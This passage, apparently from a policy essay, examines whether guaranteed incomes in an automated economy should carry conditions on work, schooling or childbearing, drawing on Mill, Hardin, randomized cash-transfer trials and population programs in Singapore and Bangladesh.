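where *E* is the well-being that the work gives other people, *M* is the benefit that the worker overlooks, and *u*′(*c*) is the well-being the worker gets from one more dollar. Suppose that *E* + *M* is 0.1 for a month's work, and that an extra 1% of income is worth the same to everybody. A person living on $1,000 a month should then receive a subsidy of about $100, and a person living on $4,000 about $400. Threatening to stop the poorer person's whole $1,000 would be ten times too strong. Both *E* and *M* can also be negative, since commuters congest the roads and some people overwork at their families' expense, and then the formula recommends a tax on work.

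Korinek and Juelfs doubt that a society could agree on these values, and they object to letting some people impose their estimates on others. They also ask whether work is the most efficient way to provide company and routine. Job loss seriously damages health, family life and children's schooling, but retirement, which also ends work, makes people happier on average. They conclude that the harm depends partly on the social meaning of not working. In the long run they favor an unconditional basic income, with public support during the transition for jobs for people who want to work. They acknowledge that their belief that new customs would replace the workplace is a conjecture. Retirees are also an imperfect guide, because they can look back on a career.

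As long as wages still matter, a work requirement has another drawback. Korinek and Juelfs show that unconditional payments let people work less, which makes labor scarcer and raises wages. Cutting benefits has the reverse effect, so a work requirement should also lower wages, including those of people who receive no benefit.

### The argument that a guaranteed living requires control of births

Conditions on childbearing have a separate rationale, which is older than the welfare state. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, argued in roughly these steps:

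1. Everyone now alive has a claim to a living, since nobody is responsible for having been born.
2. People limit their families because they fear poverty. A guarantee that also covers all their descendants removes this restraint.
3. Output cannot keep pace with an unrestrained population, so taxes for support would in time absorb the country's whole income.
4. Society could instead leave births free and give the poor no support, but only if it had no moral feeling for their children.
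5. A state that guarantees a living must therefore "provide that no person shall be born without its consent".

Mill had in mind restrictions on marriage, like those some German states imposed at the time, or severe penalties for people who had children they could not support.

He did not think that every form of relief needed such controls. He praised the Poor Law Commissioners, who had investigated English parishes before the reform of 1834. In his view they had proved that a right to relief was safe if it provided ample necessities under "conditions which they disliked", meaning restraints on recipients' freedom and the loss of some indulgences. A general behavioral condition could thus replace a rule about births by making dependence unpleasant. This remedy works only while recipients have something better than relief to go back to. If machines did the work, unpleasant conditions would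 punish people for a situation they could not leave.

The biologist Garrett Hardin revived the argument in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He described a shared pasture where each herder gains the full value of an extra animal while everyone shares the cost of overgrazing. In a welfare state, he argued, parents likewise pass on much of the cost of their children to others. For example, if a fund divides $300 billion a month among 300 million people, each receives $1,000. One more child also receives $1,000, while each parent's payment falls by a tiny fraction of a cent. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would be self-defeating, because people who responded would leave fewer descendants than those who did not. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of those affected.

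His conclusion depends on births leaving other people worse off on balance. Whether they do varies with circumstances, and governments that now pay parents to have children evidently think births benefit others.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) describe a case in which two norms that now coexist without much trouble would conflict: people decide for themselves how many children to have, and society provides for children whose parents cannot. The case involves uploads, hypothetical copies of human minds that run on computers. An upload that wanted the largest possible clan could copy itself, and its copies would share the wish. When the clan could no longer pay for electricity and computing, a welfare system might step in. But if the population grew faster than the economy, resources would run out, and uploads will "either die or their ability to reproduce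 will be curtailed".

Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not apply this conclusion to human parents. They call the existing norms suitable for contemporary societies and suggest they "might need to be modified" if some persons could reproduce very rapidly. If each woman had three children and a generation lasted thirty years, the population would grow by about 1.2% a year, and any fund that grew faster could raise its payment per head. If one upload doubled every hour, its copies would outnumber today's human population in about 33 hours, and no economy could keep up. Mill's third step is therefore plausible for minds that copy themselves, but for people it depends on how fast output grows and how many children they have.

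### Does a secure income raise births?

Mill's second step can be tested. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend since 1982, and by one estimate fertility rose about 13% over the next few years. *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation* (Luo and Zhou, 2026) compares Alaska with the rest of the United States from 1976 to 2025, following women by year of birth and age, to see whether they had more children or the same number sooner. Births rose among women in their early twenties and fell at older ages, so much of the early increase was a change in timing. Women born in the late 1960s ended up with the largest gains, and the early groups had about 0.1 more children each. For women now reaching childbearing age, Luo and Zhou project an effect close to zero. The dividend is a weak test of Mill, though, because it is too small to live on.

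How a program pays seems to matter more than whether it pays. Stecklov, Winters and colleagues (2006), in *Demographic externalities from poverty programs in developing countries*, used experimental data from three conditional programs. The Honduran program, which inadvertently rewarded childbearing, may have raised fertility by two to four percentage points. The Mexican and Nicaraguan programs lacked that incentive and had no net effect. The Honduran payments were small. According to the review *Conditional and Unconditional Cash Transfers to Improve Use of Contraception*, households with three or fewer children received about $48 a year for health care during pregnancy and after the birth, and about $38 a year for each schoolchild. The effect may not have lasted. Research summarized by J-PAL, a network that promotes randomized trials, found mixed effects on marriage and fertility thirteen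 years later.

Other evidence fits this pattern. *COVID-19 emergency cash transfer and pregnancy in Brazil* reports that payments usually increase births when they rise with the number of children, while studies of unconditional cash are inconclusive. A randomized trial in Zambia that gave cash to families with a young child found no significant effect on fertility.

*How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women* (Simanainen, 2025) uses Finland's basic income experiment, which comes closest to the payment Mill had in mind. In 2017 and 2018 the state paid randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which replaced most of their existing benefits and continued if they found a job. Between the ninth and fortieth months, 13.6% of women aged 25 to 39 in the control group had a child. The share was 2.4 percentage points lower among the 462 recipients. Chance could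 explain that difference, although an earlier gap at sixteen months was statistically clearer. Among the 126 women whose partners received the payment, the share who had a child was 7.1 points higher than the 23% in their control group, but the small sample makes that estimate imprecise.

Simanainen's explanation is that recipients postponed having children to take a temporary chance to earn more, whereas the partners' households simply became richer. If an automated economy offered few jobs, people would give up less by taking time off for a child, and the partners' behavior might be the better guide. Mill's second step could then become truer than it is now.

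The United States starts from a historic low of 1.6 births per woman, according to Chamie's *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026). Adding the largest lasting effect in Alaska would raise that to 1.7, well short of the about 2.1 needed for a generation to replace itself. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) covers new research suggesting that humanity as a whole fell below replacement this year. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak at about nine billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They find the decline in rich and poor countries, in conservative and liberal societies, and across religions. Hardin could reply that groups with a lasting preference for large families will eventually dominate. That might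 happen over several centuries, but it doesn't justify a birth condition on the next generation's income.

Even if births did rise, Mill's last step would not follow. A state could instead pay adults individually and add less for each further child, or let the payment per head grow more slowly. Withholding money from parents also harms the child, who on Mill's own principle is not responsible for having been born. Anyone who proposes limiting how many children recipients have in an automated economy must answer this objection as well as the evidence on births.

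### How much a person will accept for a payment

The economic arguments so far concern what a condition achieves. A simple model shows how strongly it presses on the recipient. Let *y* be outside income, *T* the conditional payment and *k* the burden of complying, measured as a loss of well-being. Assume that well-being rises with the natural logarithm of income, so that each extra 1% is worth the same to rich and poor. A person who refuses has ln(*y*), and one who complies has ln(*y* + *T*) − *k*. Complying is at least as good when

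ln(1 + *T*/*y*) ≥ *k*

The left-hand side is the largest burden the person will accept. It is as painful as losing a share *T*/(*y* + *T*) of their income, which is the fraction the payer controls.

| Outside income per month | Unconditional payment | Conditional payment | Largest acceptable burden | Equally painful loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | None | $1,000 | 0.22 | 20% |
| $1,000 | None | $1,000 | 0.69 | 50% |
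| $100 | None | $1,000 | 2.40 | 91% |
| $100 | $1,000 | $200 | 0.17 | 15% |

A requirement with a burden of 0.5 is about as bad as losing 39% of one's income. The person with $4,000 refuses it. The people with $1,000 and $100 accept, although they dislike it just as much. If the person with $100 first receives $1,000 unconditionally and only another $200 depends on the requirement, that person refuses too, because outside income is now $1,100 and $200 adds only 18% to it. In this example, the floor and bonus design cuts the largest burden that person would accept by a factor of fourteen, while raising the total payment by a fifth.

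The smallest payment that secures compliance is *y*(*e*^*k* − 1), which is proportional to outside income *y*. For a burden *k* of 0.5, the payer needs about $2,600 a month to persuade the person with $4,000, but only $65 to persuade the person with $100. A payer who wants the most compliance for the money will therefore recruit among the poor, even without any prejudice against them. A floor of $1,000 raises the payment needed to persuade the poorest person from $65 to about $710. Supporters of a condition can fairly object that the floor makes a useful act, such as vaccination, more expensive to obtain.

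When wages disappear, outside income falls, and people will accept heavier conditions for the same payment. For a payment of $1,000, the largest acceptable burden is 2.40 at an outside income of $100, 4.62 at $10 and 6.91 at $1, and it grows without limit as income approaches zero. Today such pressure falls on a minority. In an economy where most people had moved from $4,000 of wages to $100 of odd earnings, most of the population could be made to accept about eleven times the burden they would have accepted before for the same $1,000. Cutting the payment would do little to prevent this. At an outside income of $100, halving it to $500 lowers the limit only from 2.40 to 1.79.

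If the $1,000 is a gift, the offer is worth at most 2.40 to the recipient, but if the money is already due, the punishment for refusing is 2.40.

### Limits of the model

The logarithm is one way to describe how much more a dollar matters to the poor. In one calculation, Korinek and Juelfs use a steeper curve, with a risk aversion of 2 rather than the logarithm's 1. On that curve, the person with $100 would accept about 180 times the burden that the person with $4,000 would, compared with eleven times in the table. The difference would vanish if a dollar were worth the same to everybody, but few economists believe that, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

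The floor also has to cover actual needs. Korinek and Juelfs count only consumption above subsistence as adding to well-being. If subsistence costs $1,000 a month, the person with the floor has $100 to spare after refusing and $300 after complying, and the largest burden they would accept rises from 0.17 to 1.10. If refusing left them exactly $1,000, there would be no limit to the burden they would accept. A bonus can also be too large for the floor. Ignoring subsistence, a conditional $1,100 puts as much pressure on someone with an outside income of $1,100 as the $1,000 did on the person with $1,000.

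The model leaves out savings and help from relatives, which count as outside income. Korinek and Juelfs note that the median American family's net worth equals only about two years of income. For a family that used to earn $4,000 a month, that is $96,000, or $800 a month over ten years, ignoring interest. The largest acceptable burden for a payment of $1,000 would then be 0.81. Spread over forty years, the savings would provide only $200 a month, and the largest acceptable burden would rise to 1.79.

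The model treats the burden as fixed, but it varies and may be heavier for poor families, who live further from the clinic or depend on a child's earnings. If a child earns $60 of a family's $100 and the program pays $50 for full-time schooling, complying leaves the family with $90, so it will refuse. That is why the poorest sometimes drop out of small programs, which the model would not predict. A payment large enough to live on would outweigh such losses. Some people would also refuse certain acts at any price, on grounds of faith or bodily integrity, while the logarithm implies that everyone gives in once refusal means having nothing. The model also assumes one decision-maker, although a husband may accept money for an operation that his wife undergoes.

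Finally, the payment itself can reduce a person's outside income. Someone who has lived on $1,000 a month for several years may have left a job, lost skills or moved somewhere cheap. If their outside income has fallen from $1,000 a month to $100 as a result, the most burden they will accept has risen from 0.69 to 2.40, and the payer could add a condition they would have refused at the start.

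## Randomized trials: what conditions add to cash

A conditional cash transfer can raise school attendance through the money or through the condition. Suppose that 70% of children attend school with no program, 76% when their families receive unconditional cash, and 80% when their families receive the same amount only if the child attends. Comparing the conditional program with no program would show a gain of ten percentage points, but the condition accounts for only four of them. To separate the two effects, researchers need to randomly assign families to three groups: conditional cash, the same amount without conditions, and no cash.

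Mexico's Progresa trial, which made these programs famous, had only two groups. Officials selected 506 poor villages, and a lottery admitted 320 of them in 1998 while the other 186 waited. Every eligible family in the first 320 faced the same conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole program and cannot show how much the money alone would have achieved.

*Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) describes two kinds of indirect evidence on what conditions add. Some families in Mexico and Ecuador did not realize that the payment depended on attendance, and their children were significantly less likely to enroll. Todd and Wolpin simulated the choices of Mexican families and found that unconditional cash raised schooling only a fifth as much as conditional cash. Neither method is very reliable, since families who misunderstood the rules may have differed in other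 ways, and a simulation depends on its assumptions. Conditions may also matter only at certain ages. *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of Mexican families whom officials had mistakenly paid without conditions. Their children attended primary school as often as others but were less likely to go on to secondary school.

### The Zomba trial in Malawi

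Baird, McIntosh and Özler compared conditional and unconditional cash payments in 2008 and 2009 in Zomba, a poor farming district in southern Malawi. They selected 176 areas of about 250 households each and randomly assigned half of them to receive payments. The comparison covered 2,284 never-married girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who were in school at the start. Of these, 506 lived in areas where payments depended on school attendance, 283 in areas where payments were unconditional, and 1,495 in areas without payments.

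Parents received between $4 and $10 a month and the girl between $1 and $5, with the amounts set by lottery. The average total of $10 was nearly a tenth of an average household's consumption. In the conditional areas, staff checked each girl's attendance every month and withheld the next payment if she had missed more than 20% of school days. She could regain the money by going back to school. The program also paid secondary school fees for the conditional group and gave the unconditional group an equivalent sum in cash.

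Girls with unconditional payments mostly understood the rules. Of fifteen the researchers interviewed, only one had feared losing money if she left school. But many had friends in the conditional group and knew that the organizers cared about education, so even without a condition they had some hint that they should stay in school.

The result on schooling depended on whom the researchers asked. According to the girls, unconditional cash had kept them in school longer than conditional cash. Their teachers reported the opposite, and school registers supported the teachers. Among girls without payments who said that they were enrolled in mid-2009, 17% had never attended that term. Girls in the conditional group exaggerated much less, perhaps because they knew that the program was checking. Using the teachers' reports, the researchers found that unconditional cash had raised enrollment only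 43% as much as conditional cash. The other main results, from the first half of 2010, pointed in different directions:

| Outcome | Without payments | Conditional cash | Unconditional cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance in 2009 among enrolled girls | 69% to 85%, depending on the term | 8 points higher | No clear difference |
| English test | Reference group | 0.14 standard deviations higher | No clear difference |
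| Ever married | 18% | No clear difference | 7.9 points lower |
| Ever pregnant | About 25% | No clear difference | 6.7 points lower |

Conditional cash kept more girls in school, but unconditional cash did more to prevent early marriage and pregnancy. The results differed because girls who left school lost conditional cash but kept unconditional cash. By early 2010, about 61% of the girls would have stayed in school with unconditional cash or none, another 8% would have stayed only if the payment required it, and 31% would have left either way. Almost no enrolled girls were married, while about half of those who had left school were. The condition kept roughly six girls in a hundred from dropping out, which should have prevented about three marriages per hundred girls, too few to detect in a sample of this size. Many more girls had left school, and those who still received unconditional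 cash had a marriage rate about half that of dropouts in the other two groups.

That last comparison is weaker than the rest, because the payments may have influenced which girls left school. The difference in marriage between the full groups does not depend on comparing dropouts. In *Cash or condition?*, 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programs, describes a replication study by Maira Reimao that set out to examine the problem with comparing dropouts. 3ie also lists a question about the extra cash for girls eligible for secondary school.

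A lottery set the payment amounts. In the conditional group, the smallest total, $5 a month, raised enrollment as much as larger payments did. In the unconditional group, each additional dollar to the parents lowered the share of girls who married by 1.7 percentage points. A payer interested only in attendance would therefore have set a condition and paid $5, with no reason to give more, even though families gained from every extra dollar.

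Baird and colleagues also suggest that the condition worked best in the first term of the year, when food is scarcest and households most need cash. That would be evidence of pressure on people with few alternatives, but the data are ambiguous. The 2009 gap in attendance between the two paid groups could have been due to chance, and the gap was statistically clear only in early 2010, after the payments had stopped.

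### After the payments ended

In *When the Money Runs Out*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) report that nearly all the advantages of unconditional cash had disappeared by 2012, more than two years after the last payment. Marriages and pregnancies surged in the unconditional group as soon as the money stopped. By 2012 these young women were as likely as the others to have married or had a child, although those who married had done so about half a year later. In 2010 their HIV rate had been less than half that of the group without payments, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, but that gap had also closed by 2012.

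Women from the unconditional group scored lower on an index of empowerment, which covers self-esteem, social participation and aspirations. The difference was largest among those who had married. The researchers suggest that the rush of marriages after the payments ended may explain the lower scores. But after they adjusted for the higher chance of a false positive when testing fourteen main outcomes, no result in this group was statistically significant. Children born to recipients during the program were taller for their age, which may be a lasting benefit.

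Conditional cash had no clear long-term effect on girls who had been in school at the start either, since 88% of their peers finished primary school without it. It had much larger effects on a separate group of 889 girls who had already dropped out. Those in treated areas were all offered conditional cash, and by 2012 they had completed about 0.6 more years of school than dropouts without payments, were 10.7 percentage points less likely to have married, and had about 0.15 fewer children each. But they earned no more and reported no greater well-being or control over their lives. No dropouts received unconditional cash, so nobody knows how many would have returned to school with the money alone.

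The follow-up supports conditions on one point, since the women kept their extra schooling after the payments ended. It also shows how much the unconditional group's choices had depended on continued payment. Two years of support postponed marriages that families then arranged once the payments stopped, much as one would expect if poverty had been driving those marriages.

### A label instead of a condition in Morocco

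In 2008, Morocco's education ministry planned a conditional cash program called Tayssir to reduce dropout from rural primary schools. Benhassine and colleagues persuaded it to also test a looser version. They randomly assigned 260 of 320 rural school districts to receive payments and the other 60 to receive none. In some of the 260, parents had to enroll their child with the headmaster but then received the money regardless of attendance. Posters presented this labelled cash transfer as help with schooling. In the others, a child who missed more than four days in a month lost that month's payment. The payments were small, at $8 to $13 a month per child and about 5% of household spending.

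After two years, 73.7% of children aged 6 to 15 in the areas without payments were attending school. Labelled cash paid to fathers raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points, and the gain was almost the same when mothers were paid instead. Making the payments conditional lowered the gain by about two points. Among children in the household survey who were enrolled at the start, labelled cash cut the dropout rate from 10% to 2.4%.

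The condition did the most harm among children who had already left school. In areas without payments, 14.7% returned, compared with 26.8% where fathers received labelled cash. Conditional cash brought back fewer children than labelled cash did. The gap was widest for girls, whose return rate rose by 11 points with the label but hardly at all when fathers faced a condition. Benhassine and colleagues think that headmasters or parents may not have signed up children they expected to break the rule, so the condition may have excluded children before anyone checked their attendance. Many would probably have met it, since enrolled children missed only about one day a month on average.

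The trial is a weaker test of conditions than it seems, because most parents did not know which rule applied to them. In the first year, about half of parents in both kinds of area thought that payments depended on attendance. By the second year, most parents in the conditional areas believed that the amounts were fixed. Few had ever lost money, and late payments made the rules hard to infer. The ministry therefore compared labeled cash with labeled cash plus a rule that few parents had noticed. No area received unlabeled cash, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the label.

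The message seems to have mattered, because parents in all the paid areas came to think more highly of education and of their local school, although the payments had changed neither. This is persuasion, since with only a label, an unconvinced parent could keep the child at home without losing the income. A label may work less well when the act is burdensome or when recipients distrust the government that recommends it. But for schooling, in a country where most parents already favored it, the label worked at least as well as the condition, and officials did not have to pay for monitoring.

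### How much enforcement matters

Few trials compare conditional cash, unconditional cash and no cash. Anagol, Fujiwara and Navarrete (2025), in *Conditioning Out the Poor?*, count three. Conditional cash raised enrollment more than unconditional cash in Zomba and Burkina Faso, while a trial by Robertson and colleagues in Zimbabwe found no difference. Benhassine and colleagues, writing about an earlier version of the Burkina Faso study, report that the overall gap there was not statistically significant. The condition did help girls and children who had been out of school, the reverse of the pattern in Morocco.

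Reviewers have therefore compared programs across countries. *Conditional, unconditional and everything in between* (Baird, Ferreira and colleagues, 2014) covered 35 studies and found that cash transfers raised school enrollment both with and without conditions. The effect was larger with conditions, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The pattern was clearer when the reviewers sorted programs by strictness. Where officials monitored attendance and penalized absence, the odds that a child was enrolled rose by 60%. An earlier version of the review, *Relative Effectiveness of Conditional and Unconditional Cash Transfers for Schooling Outcomes* (2013), put the increase at 18% to 25% for programs with no conditions or with unmonitored ones.

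The differences in enrollment are smaller than these odds suggest. If 80 of 100 children are enrolled, the odds are four to one. A 60% increase makes them 6.4 to one, or about 86 children, and a 25% increase makes them five to one, or about 83. The strictest programs would add roughly three more children in a hundred than the loosest. The gap would be wider where fewer children were enrolled to begin with.

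This ranking does not come from random assignment. Governments that enforce conditions may also pay more, run better schools or start with lower enrollment, and any of these could explain part of the difference. Other reviews give mixed answers. *Impact of social protection on gender equality in low‐ and middle‐income countries*, a review of earlier reviews, finds no difference in enrollment between conditional and unconditional programs, though it relies partly on the same work by Baird and colleagues. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies testing effects of cash transfers* finds that conditional programs did more for young children's thinking, language and social skills, probably because they often required clinic visits, which directly benefit small children.

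Cash transfers have their weakest effects on learning, whatever their design. Baird and colleagues' review found that payments improved test scores slightly at best, and Fiszbein and Schady had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier. A condition on attendance gets children into school, but how much they gain from being there depends on the school. If the aim is to educate children, the payer is enforcing attendance, which is only a partial measure of education.

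### Who misses the conditions

The poorest people often go without conditional payments, although the economic model of these payments implies that they will accept the heaviest burdens to get them. Anagol and colleagues reanalyzed five randomized trials of conditional programs to see who failed to meet the most basic requirement, enrollment in school. They compared families' consumption before any payments began, so the programs could not have caused the differences.

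| Program | Eligible children not enrolled | Their families' consumption | Payment as share of consumption per person | Gain in well-being, compared with unconditional cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi (Zomba) | 36.8% | 25% lower | 25.2% | 67.5% |
| Morocco | 20.8% | 4–6% lower | 3.0% | 93–96% |
| Mexico | 19.7% | 4–6% lower | 18.4% | 93–96% |
| Tanzania | 15.6% | 4–6% lower | 6.2% | 93–96% |
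| Nicaragua | 9.0% | 8% higher | 11.2% | About 100% |

The children who missed out were poorer on average in four of the five programs, though the gap was large only in Malawi. The exception was Nicaragua, where the result is based on 64 children. Nearly all young children met the condition, but the share who failed to meet it rose sharply in the teenage years.

The last column compares each program with a hypothetical one that spends the same total but pays every eligible child. Anagol and colleagues assume that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a person who consumes half as much. They divide the gain in well-being from the conditional program by the gain from the unconditional one, for now leaving out any benefit from extra schooling.

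If a program has $20 for two families who each live on $100 a month, and only one meets the condition, that family receives all $20. An even split would raise total well-being more, because a second $10 helps a family less than the first. On the curve that Anagol and colleagues use to relate income to well-being, the conditional program delivers 88% of the gain from an even split. If the family that misses the condition lives on only $75, the figure falls to 54%. Some of the loss comes from paying fewer families and some from missing the poorer ones. In Malawi, paying fewer girls by itself would have reduced the gain to about 82%, and the poverty of the excluded girls brought it down to 67.5%.

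The condition is worthwhile only if the extra schooling makes up for this loss. Anagol and colleagues value that schooling in two ways. First, they rely on the parents' judgment. A family that would keep a child at home even with unconditional cash has shown that it values schooling at less than the income the child brings in, so the schooling can be worth at most that income. Second, they assume that schooling raises a household's consumption by 3% for fifty years, a figure they consider cautious, and they count each later year 10% less than the one before.

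They then ask how many times more highly the state must value the extra schooling than the first or second method does. The answer is

*θ* = 1 + (1 − *R*) / *G*

where *R* is the conditional program's gain relative to unconditional cash, now including the schooling, and *G* is the part of the gain that comes from children whom the condition brought into school. For Mexico, with parents' own valuation, *R* is 0.954 and *G* is 0.044, so the state must value the schooling about twice as highly as the parents do. For older Mexican children the multiple is about three, and for Malawi it is 9.2. With the second method, the condition needs no such extra weight in most of the programs. In Malawi it still needs a multiple of two.

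Whether these data support the condition depends on whether parents who keep a child at home are making a mistake. Even if parents do undervalue schooling, the state would have to be very sure of its own estimate of schooling's value to deny payments to more than a third of the girls in Zomba, a group that was also the most likely to marry early.

Anagol and colleagues have no records of who actually lost money, so they treat every child who is not enrolled as unpaid. This probably exaggerates the cost of conditions, because Mexico enforced its rules only loosely and some of the families they count as excluded may have kept their payments. But the comparison also omits the cost of checking compliance, which understates the cost of conditions. In Morocco, conditional payments cost 30% more to administer than labelled ones.

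The analysis also shows that a condition changes little where nearly all children already attend school, so an official who wants results will aim it at teenagers who tend to leave. But more of those teenagers will fail to meet it, and the larger its effect on the rest, the more the excluded teenagers lose. Anagol and colleagues suggest considering something close to a floor and bonus design, in which a teenager who left school would lose only the bonus.

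### Paying for private conduct

School attendance is public, and teachers already record it. Some researchers have also paid people for their marital and sexual conduct, which is closer to the conditions that people find most objectionable.

In southern Bangladesh, Buchmann, Field and colleagues offered families cooking oil worth about $16 a year if a daughter aged 15 to 17 remained unmarried (*A Signal to End Child Marriage*, 2023). The offer reduced marriage before 18 by about a fifth. A separate program of classes and mentoring for girls, meant to change attitudes, did not reduce child marriage.

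The gift of oil was so small that it can hardly have outweighed the effect of a marriage on a family's budget. The researchers' explanation is that men's families read a delay as a sign that something is wrong with the bride, so parents marry daughters early even if everyone would prefer to wait. The oil gave parents a respectable reason to wait. No group received oil without the condition, but a gift this small would have done little to relieve poverty, so the condition probably produced most of the effect. This is close to the best case for a behavioral condition, because a family that refused lost very little, the rule helped people do something that many of them already wanted to do, and it aimed to prevent a harm to the girl herself.

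Payments for avoiding infection have had less success. In rural Tanzania, de Walque, Dow and colleagues enrolled 2,399 people aged 18 to 30 and tested them every four months for curable sexually transmitted infections. *Incentivising Safe Sex* (2012) reports that after a year, infection was about a quarter less common among those who could earn $20 for each clean test than among people who received no payment. An offer of $10 had no effect, and neither sum had made a difference after four or eight months. In Malawi, Kohler and Thornton offered adults up to several months' wages if their HIV status had not changed after about a year. *Conditional Cash Transfers and HIV/AIDS Prevention* (2012) reports no effect on infection or on sexual behavior during that time. Shortly after the payout, men who had received money were nine percentage points more likely to have risky sex, while women were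 about seven points less likely.

Making payments conditional on staying free of a sexually transmitted infection creates two problems that a school attendance condition does not. First, infection also depends on a partner, who may be unfaithful or violent, so a woman who cannot insist on a condom may lose the payment because of her partner's conduct. Second, enforcement requires medical tests, and anyone who learns that a neighbor was not paid can guess why.

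Neither of these experiments included an unconditional payment of equal size. This is a serious gap because, in Zomba, unconditional payments lowered early marriage and perhaps HIV while they lasted. Most of the wider literature has the same limitation. *Can cash transfer interventions increase contraceptive use and reduce adolescent birth* reviews fifteen studies and finds that most tested conditional payments, usually tied to school. According to *Female empowerment to improve sexual and reproductive health outcomes*, school-conditioned payments in South Africa did not raise attendance, which was already high, but young women who received them reported less partner violence and less unprotected sex. If attendance did not change, something else must have helped, most likely the money.

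### What people do with $1,000 a month

The OpenResearch trial is the largest American test of how people behave on income support without a work requirement. A nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund ran the trial. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while another 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40, and their household incomes averaged about $30,000 a year at the start.

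In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues report that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group. The share in the labor force fell by two percentage points, and recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount to recipients. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs. On average, recipients invested no more in education, though younger ones may have studied more.

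Supporters of work requirements can fairly cite these results. People worked less when nobody required them to work, and they did not spend the extra time on anything taxpayers would obviously prefer. But the reduction was modest. Recipients lost earnings equal to about an eighth of the $12,000 a year they received, and most went on working. The trial had no group with a work condition, so it does not show how many of the lost hours a condition would have restored or how many people would have lost their payments instead.

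### Consent, quotas, scale and dependence

These researchers all measured what people did, but consent concerns why they did it. In Zomba, the 8% of girls who stayed in school only because the payment required it count as a success for the condition. Some may have wanted to study and needed an excuse to resist a suitor or a parent. Others may have stayed because their families needed the $5. The two groups would look the same in a school register, although only the second was serving a purpose it did not share. Interviews can distinguish them better than attendance data.

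Trials also remove much of what makes official programs dangerous. Ethics committees review the offer in advance, and participants may leave. In Zomba, a local charity handled the payments, and its staff had no attendance quota to meet. The researchers worried that teachers might falsify registers out of kindness or for bribes, so they made surprise visits to schools, found that the records matched in all but one, and stopped checking. Someone who loses pay or a job for missing a target has far more reason to falsify records or threaten people. No ethics committee would let researchers assign such quotas at random to measure the damage, so the evidence on sterilization quotas has to come from states that imposed them.

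A national program also changes things that a trial holds fixed. If every poor family in a country received money for keeping daughters unmarried, dowries and the age at which men marry could change. A work requirement for millions of people may affect wages in a way that one for a few thousand does not. Enforcement changes too, as Anagol and colleagues note, because a ministry cannot supervise every school as closely as researchers supervise a pilot. Morocco's ministry could not make its rule clear to parents even in a few hundred districts.

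Participants depended on the payments much less than people without wages would. Payments in Zomba were about a tenth of household consumption and lasted two years. In the OpenResearch trial, the $1,000 was less than a third of an average household's income, and participants knew it would end after three years. People in that position have good reason to keep a job and maintain ties with relatives, so these trials could not show how much a lifelong payment would reduce people's other income.

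## Population programs at national scale: measured effects on births and poverty

Governments that reward or penalize people for the size of their families have almost never tested the policy by random assignment first. They have applied it to everyone at once, often in years when incomes, girls' schooling and access to contraception were also improving, each of which tends to lower births. Rowlands and Regmi (2022), in *The Use of Forced Sterilisation as a Key Component of Population Policy*, note that the world's fertility rate fell from 5 children per woman in 1960 to 2.5 in 2014, and that it fell in countries with and without population policies. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how many births there would have been without a program before crediting it with any effect.

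### Singapore's penalties and its sterilization grant

From 1969, Singapore attached penalties for large families to services that most people used. Yap Mui Teng describes the rules in a chapter of the World Bank's *The Global Family Planning Revolution* (2007). Public hospitals charged more for each additional birth. Maternity leave covered three children, and later only two, and tax relief stopped after the third. Small families had priority for public apartments and popular primary schools. Hospitals waived delivery fees for subsidized patients who accepted sterilization, and civil servants who did so got a week's paid leave.

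These penalties were fairly mild. No child went without a school place, and Yap thinks the housing authority probably never refused an eligible family. Fertility fell from 5.1 children per woman in 1965 to replacement level in 1975, five years ahead of the official target, and to 1.8 in 1980.

Nobody knows how much of this the penalties achieved. Fertility had begun to fall before the program existed, and the government introduced the penalties while it was legalizing abortion and offering sterilization for S$5, and while many more women were taking jobs. Yap considers direct measurement impossible. By one estimate, the national program prevented almost 190,000 births between 1967 and 1976, but this figure counts births prevented by the program's contraceptives and assumes that the users would otherwise have used none. The pill accounted for more than half of the prevented births and sterilization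 for about a fifth. In a 1982 survey, between 6% and 24% of people who had completed their families said the various incentives and penalties had affected their decision.

South Korea is a rough comparison. Contraceptive use there rose from under 10% of married couples in 1964 to about 45% by the mid-1970s, before the government offered couples any incentives. But officials had targets to meet, so the program still involved some pressure.

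In 1984, Singapore offered a much larger payment to a narrower group. Parents with low incomes and little schooling could receive a housing grant of S$10,000, about two-thirds of the country's annual output per person, if they were sterilized after their second child. Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew had complained that educated women were having too few children and uneducated women too many. At the same time, the government gave educated mothers more tax relief and raised hospital charges for third births.

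The grant had no visible effect. Doctors sterilized 5,571 women in 1983, 5,417 in 1984, 5,233 in 1985 and 4,504 in 1986. These totals were already falling and include women who did not qualify, so a small response could go unnoticed, but they rule out a rush of poor families to take the money. Many of those who wanted the operation had probably already had it, since 23% of married couples relied on sterilization by 1982.

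### Payments to the poor in Bangladesh and India

In the 1980s, Bangladesh gave people 175 taka and a garment if they were sterilized. The cash was worth around $6, or about ten days of average income per person. The American aid agency described such payments as compensation for transport, food and lost wages. *Population Patrol*, an article critical of the program, objects that a hungry person could buy many meals for 175 taka. Both can be true, because a laborer who missed several days of work roughly broke even, while someone who had no work in the lean season kept most of the money.

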